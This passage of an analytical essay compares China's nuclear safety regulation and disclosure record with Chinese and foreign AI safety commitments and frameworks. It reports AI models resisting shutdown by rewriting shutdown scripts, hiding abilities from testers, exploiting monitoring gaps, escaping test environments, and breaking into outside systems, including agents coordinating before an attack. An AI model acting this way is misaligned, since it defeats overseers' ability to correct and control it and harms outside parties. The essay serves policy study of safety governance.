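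The NNSA knew about the fuel damage and had revised a limit because of it, but said nothing publicly until CNN reported it. It had quickly disclosed the much less important gas release in April, including the amount released. Rated events go through a reporting system with forms and deadlines, but fuel deteriorating slowly within the permitted limits has no rating, and nobody was obliged to tell the public about it.

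French disclosure is imperfect too. EDF had known about the fuel problem since the previous October, and it also made no public statement until CNN's report appeared. It may have felt bound to stay quiet as a 30 per cent owner of a Chinese joint company, but the French public had an interest in knowing because it owned most of EDF and was paying for another EPR at Flamanville. The two countries differ more in how they handle faults at home. France's regulator publishes its findings on individual events and can criticise a state-owned operator by name, and French campaigners and local information committees can press it for more information.

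### What China has to publish

The Nuclear Safety Law, in force since 2018, has a chapter on openness. The government must disclose the results of its supervision, the general state of safety and information on radioactivity in the environment, according to CGTN (2024), the state broadcaster's international arm. Operators must publish their safety management rules, the condition of their plants, monitoring data and an annual safety report. The chapter sets no fixed deadline for plants to announce minor faults. State and commercial secrets are exempt, and *Nuclear Safety in China* (2019), a government white paper from the State Council Information Office, defends every country's right "to protect sensitive nuclear safety information".

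The NNSA meets part of this duty well. Its 2017 report gives each reactor's output, each plant's radiation doses, the reference number of every approval and a line on every event, such as someone opening the wrong valve at Ningde on 4 May. But it describes inspections only by date and subject. For Daya Bay it lists a single visit, a check before unit 2 restarted after refuelling, and doesn't include what the inspectors found. The government's website dates the report April 2019, more than two years after the earliest events in it.

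Even where the disclosure rules are strictest, small events can take months to become public. On 27 November 2024, staff at Ling Ao 1 failed to close a valve during an operation, and the water level in a tank fell. They noticed and stopped the operation. The plant classified the event as level 0 and reported it to the national regulator on 17 March 2025, 110 days later, according to Macau Daily Times' *Authorities report a Level 0 incident at Ling Ao Nuclear Power Plant*, which relied on a notice passed on from Guangdong. A promise to announce events within two working days of confirming them is much less useful if confirmation takes almost four months. Nobody was in danger, and the delay may simply reflect a slow investigation, but the plant's neighbours had to wait for its outcome to hear of the mistake.

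Disclosure has improved a good deal since the Qinshan fault in 1998, when a reactor could be broken for a year before the public heard about it. The regulator now publishes routine events by name and cause, and in 2021 it answered a foreign report with figures within two days. The improvement is largest for events that fit a category in the reporting system, most of which are trivial. When faults are awkward or hard to classify, the first public account has usually come from foreign sources. These were foreign reporters in 1999 and 2010, and a French company's letter to Washington in 2021.

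Those outside channels cover less and less of the fleet. CLP has a stake in Daya Bay, and EDF has one in Taishan. The Hualong One reactors now being built along the coast are Chinese designs, and most of their sites have no foreign shareholder on the board. If fuel at one of those sites began to fail as Taishan's did, while the coolant's radioactivity stayed within its limit, everyone who knew would work for the operator, its Chinese suppliers or the state.

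## What can the nuclear record say about Chinese AI safety commitments?

Since 2024, Chinese AI companies, researchers and government bodies have issued safety pledges and frameworks. Some closely resemble foreign texts, as China's first reactor regulations did. The nuclear record offers some guidance on how seriously to take such texts, but the analogy is only as strong as the similarity between the two industries.

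### Pledges, frameworks and rules

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK government's voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included the Chinese company Zhipu, since renamed Z.AI, according to the UK government. MLex (2025) reported that more Chinese companies, including MiniMax, had joined by February 2025. Signatories promised to publish how they assess severe risks and which ones they consider intolerable. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below their own threshold.

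In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, and be more transparent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the text very similar to that of the Seoul commitments. Both include red-teaming, in which a company attacks its own model to find out what harm the model could do.

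The most detailed Chinese texts come from researchers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and a second version a year later. Its "red lines" are outcomes that a developer must not allow, and its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger precautions. These lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control.

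Concordia and Z.AI added a companion for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many leading Chinese models have open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends stricter limits for them than for models that stay on the company's servers, because a developer cannot monitor or recall downloaded weights, and a user can undo the safety training with a small number of harmful examples. The framework sorts models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for staged or restricted release, and a red zone in which the developer suspends release.

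The government's main text on AI safety is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Earlier versions appeared in 2024 and 2025. Version 3.0 describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers and broke into outside computer systems. It calls for keeping AI under human control at all times, but also makes promoting innovation the "first priority".

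DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), it sorts unreleased models into three tiers by comparing them with their rivals. An L1 model is weaker than the best open-weight model in a given field, such as cyberattacks. An L2 model at least matches that model but is weaker than the best models available only through controlled channels. An L3 model at least matches those too. A new ethics committee must approve any release of L2 or L3 weights.

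| Commitment | Legal force | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | None | The company |
| Chinese industry pledge, 2024 | None | The company |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia framework, 2025 and 2026 | None | The company, if it adopts the framework |
| Government framework 3.0, 2026 | Guidance | Nobody, under the framework alone |
| Registration of public AI services | Binding | The CAC |
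| DeepSeek policy, 2026 | None | DeepSeek's own committee |

### A missing middle tier

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, described the government framework as guidance rather than mandatory law, but said regulators can still use it to assess a company (华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). The framework is a little weaker than the HAD guides for nuclear plants, because a plant that departs from a guide must justify its own method to the NNSA, while an AI developer has no general duty to justify ignoring the framework.

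China has binding rules for AI. Companies must register with the authorities any generative AI service that has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". By April 2025 the registry listed 3,739 tools from about 2,353 firms, according to an article carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. A national standard for such services, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect that November, but the "GB/T" in its number means it is recommended, not mandatory. Because the registration rule selects services by their influence on the public, it could miss a model that is good at breaking into power grids but has no public chat service.

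China also added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. According to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the article says the government will support research and improve ethics guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight. These are tasks for the state, so an inspector could not cite them against a developer. In November 2026, officials spoke of legislation and standards that would cover AI from development to deployment, but AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable in the reports. According to Geopolitechs' earlier *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules and was keeping its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

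The NNSA regulated reactors for 31 years without a nuclear safety law, so China's lack of a general AI law matters less than it may seem. But the NNSA had the binding HAF regulations. Chinese AI governance has broad principles and detailed guidance, but little that obliges a developer to test for dangerous abilities and stop if it finds them.

### Who could refuse

The NNSA struggled with state companies whose chiefs had rank and connections. The CAC could probably stop a model, if it wanted to, more easily than the NNSA could stop a reactor. A second analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the CAC China's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, and many of the developers are private companies with no place in the official hierarchy.

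We don't know whether the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would reject a model on safety grounds. According to MEXC, the authorities publish lists of approved services but often give rejected applicants little explanation. Outsiders cannot tell from these lists whether the CAC has ever rejected a model because it was dangerous rather than because it gave politically unwelcome answers.

For most of the risks in these frameworks, the developer therefore makes the decision. DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts but does not have to. A comparable arrangement at Daya Bay would have let the plant's managers decide whether to load the fuel.

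The policy is sensible in other respects. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek approves online service and the release of weights separately, and refers to the red lines of the Shanghai framework. Liu's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (2026) explains that DeepSeek also tests models intended for open release without the filters that protect its online service. It may release an L3 model only if the remaining risk is below the red lines by a sufficient margin. AI developers have no agreed way to calculate that margin, whereas reactor designers calculate theirs from the strength of steel and the decay heat of the fuel.

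### Conduct and cost

There is more evidence on how Chinese models behave than on how the companies behave. DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November. Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two had agreed the fee in advance. In one test the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews, it did so 40 per cent of the time without DeepSeek's filters and 12 per cent with them. The filters run only on DeepSeek's servers, so the 40 per cent figure is the relevant one for anyone who downloads the weights.

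Press coverage was mixed. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reported improvements but also safeguards that could be bypassed. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported similar findings by a Chinese safety group on DeepSeek's latest model. The group found that the model also exploited gaps in monitoring and followed deceptive instructions during long tasks.

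Paying for a test and giving up control of the result is good evidence of openness. The unwelcome figures came from a tester the developer had hired, unlike the news of Taishan's damaged fuel. But if "0813" is the version's date, as it appears to be, the assessment came out more than three months after the model, too late to influence that release, though it could influence the next one.

There is less evidence on the 2024 industry pledge. In July 2025, DeepSeek and other signatories described how they had carried it out, but these were the companies' own accounts. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that Chinese developers had begun to adapt some measures pioneered abroad, and asked whether China's new AI safety body represented real momentum or "mere symbolism". An independent study comparing each company's promises with its internal records would help show whether the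 pledge was kept, but no Chinese rule provides the access it would need.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has at least applied its framework, publishing a first set of risk tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The 2026 edition added 17 harder cyberattack scenarios and a method in which one side attacks software while the other patches it. Such work can show that a model has crossed a yellow line, but not what the developer did next.

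Concordia helped produce much of this evidence. It co-wrote the frameworks, carried out the biological and chemical tests for the laboratory's first report, tests models for a fee, and publishes a newsletter on the subject. It may do all of this well, but, as with the French advisers at Daya Bay, there is no real independent assessment to check its work against.

Some developers have delayed or limited releases. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, the company let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that MiniMax restricted some abilities of its M4 model in December 2026. In the company's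 tests, M4 had escaped its closed test environment and attacked MiniMax's infrastructure. MiniMax was a Seoul signatory, so whether it kept its promise by restricting the release depends on the threshold it had set itself.

These steps probably cost less than a reactor outage. A developer that holds back free weights while selling access to the same model may gain customers. It would be stronger evidence if a company refused to offer a finished model in any form while its rivals released theirs. For this reason, Liu doubts that companies will always keep self-imposed promises, and thinks we have yet to see what happens when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

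Disclosure is voluntary for most faults of this kind. MiniMax chose to report M4's escape. The government framework describes several incidents in which models resisted shutdown or broke into real systems, but attributes them only to "individual models". The NNSA's annual report, by contrast, names the plant even for trivial events.

### OpenAI under the same tests

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, also signed the Seoul commitments. It does not pass all five tests either.

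European rules require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, which gives OpenAI some binding duties. In the United States, the White House has decided not to publish its framework for evaluating advanced AI, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*. The public therefore cannot judge what would lead the government to object to a model. OpenAI, like DeepSeek, largely sets its own thresholds. Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by December 2025, but shortcomings in them are inevitable while standards for managing AI risk are so new, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

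OpenAI had a serious failure in July 2026, when its AI agents got out of a supposedly secure internal environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published an account of the incident, and it later emerged that the agents had been communicating and working together beforehand. Liu reports that OpenAI wrote in November that it had paused training an internal model to meet its safety standards. If the pause was long, it was a larger sacrifice than delaying a download, because it held up the product itself.

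A developer that reports more incidents may simply be more open, as with French and Chinese reactors. The Hugging Face attack therefore does not by itself show that OpenAI is less careful than Chinese developers. A Chinese developer with no published incidents may have better controls or weaker models, or may disclose less.

### What helped with reactors

The drafters of China's first reactor regulations could copy the IAEA's codes, but there is no equivalent for AI. Tse and colleagues write that there is no consensus on how to manage the risks of open-weight models. They add that existing tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are, and that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

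China is writing its own standards instead. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported a state-led effort to build a common safety test. According to AI Safety in China, TC260's priorities for 2026 include rules for AI agents and a grading of risks. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the working group on AI safety standards. His laboratory also builds models, so he is helping to set rules for his own industry. On the other hand, TC260 has revised its framework every year, whereas with reactor rules China sometimes waited for an international body's next edition. Non-binding guidance like TC260's is also much easier to revise, however.

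Foreign companies, above all Framatome, EDF and CLP, did much to make China's early reactor rules effective in practice. Chinese AI companies train their own models, and no foreign supplier has a contractual right to inspect the work. TC260's framework even lists foreign export controls and technological monopolies among the dangers to AI safety. The MIT licence lets foreigners use DeepSeek's weights freely but gives them no right to demand changes. European law is the most likely source of outside pressure, since it also applies to Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe.

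Releasing open weights resembles loading a reactor with fuel for the first time, which requires the NNSA's approval, except that the developer can never reverse the release. China's registration system could become a similar licence if it included tests for dangerous abilities and covered the release of weights as well as public services.

Invited foreign review hardly exists for AI, though Chinese and foreign scientists do work together. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists five people from Chinese institutions on a steering committee of fourteen, all acting in a personal capacity. They consider what researchers should study, not whether a given company is safe. Zhou has suggested that countries recognise one another's test results, which would be a step towards peer review. According to Ma, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish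 a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its stated aims are broad, and Ma does not mention any power to inspect.

Open weights partly make up for this, because foreign researchers can download a Chinese model and test it without an invitation. But they can examine only the finished model, so they cannot check whether the developer ignored a warning during training. When a company withholds its most dangerous weights, it keeps them from criminals but also from foreign testers.

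### How far the comparison reaches

The nuclear record supports a few cautious expectations. China will probably keep its AI safety texts close to the best foreign ones, as it did with reactor design codes, so a well-written framework is evidence of little more than formal adoption. Rules that require several ministries to share power are likely to come slowly. The public will probably hear least about faults that fit no reporting category, such as a model that behaves oddly in training but breaks no rule.

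China's top leaders also supported safety in the nuclear case, and that support was just as hard to interpret. In 2026 Xi Jinping referred publicly to "loss of control" of AI, apparently for the first time. DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that he may not mean the same thing by the phrase as AI safety researchers do. With reactors, the leadership's concern led to a halt only after a disaster abroad.

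Several differences make even these expectations uncertain. A few state companies run China's 59 reactors, while *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of nearly 1,000 large language models in the country. The NNSA could post resident inspectors at every plant, but nobody could do that for every team that modifies a downloaded model. Reactors also take years to build and then change slowly, which allowed China's regulator to catch up with rules it had adopted too early. By contrast, Concordia, which monitors advanced models, recorded a severalfold rise in its risk indices in a single update in August 2026, according to AI Safety in China.

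The companies' own interests may matter most. A reactor's owner would lose money in a meltdown, whereas an AI developer may lose nothing if its model helps a stranger attack a hospital. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm. AI regulators can therefore rely less on companies' self-interest than the NNSA could.
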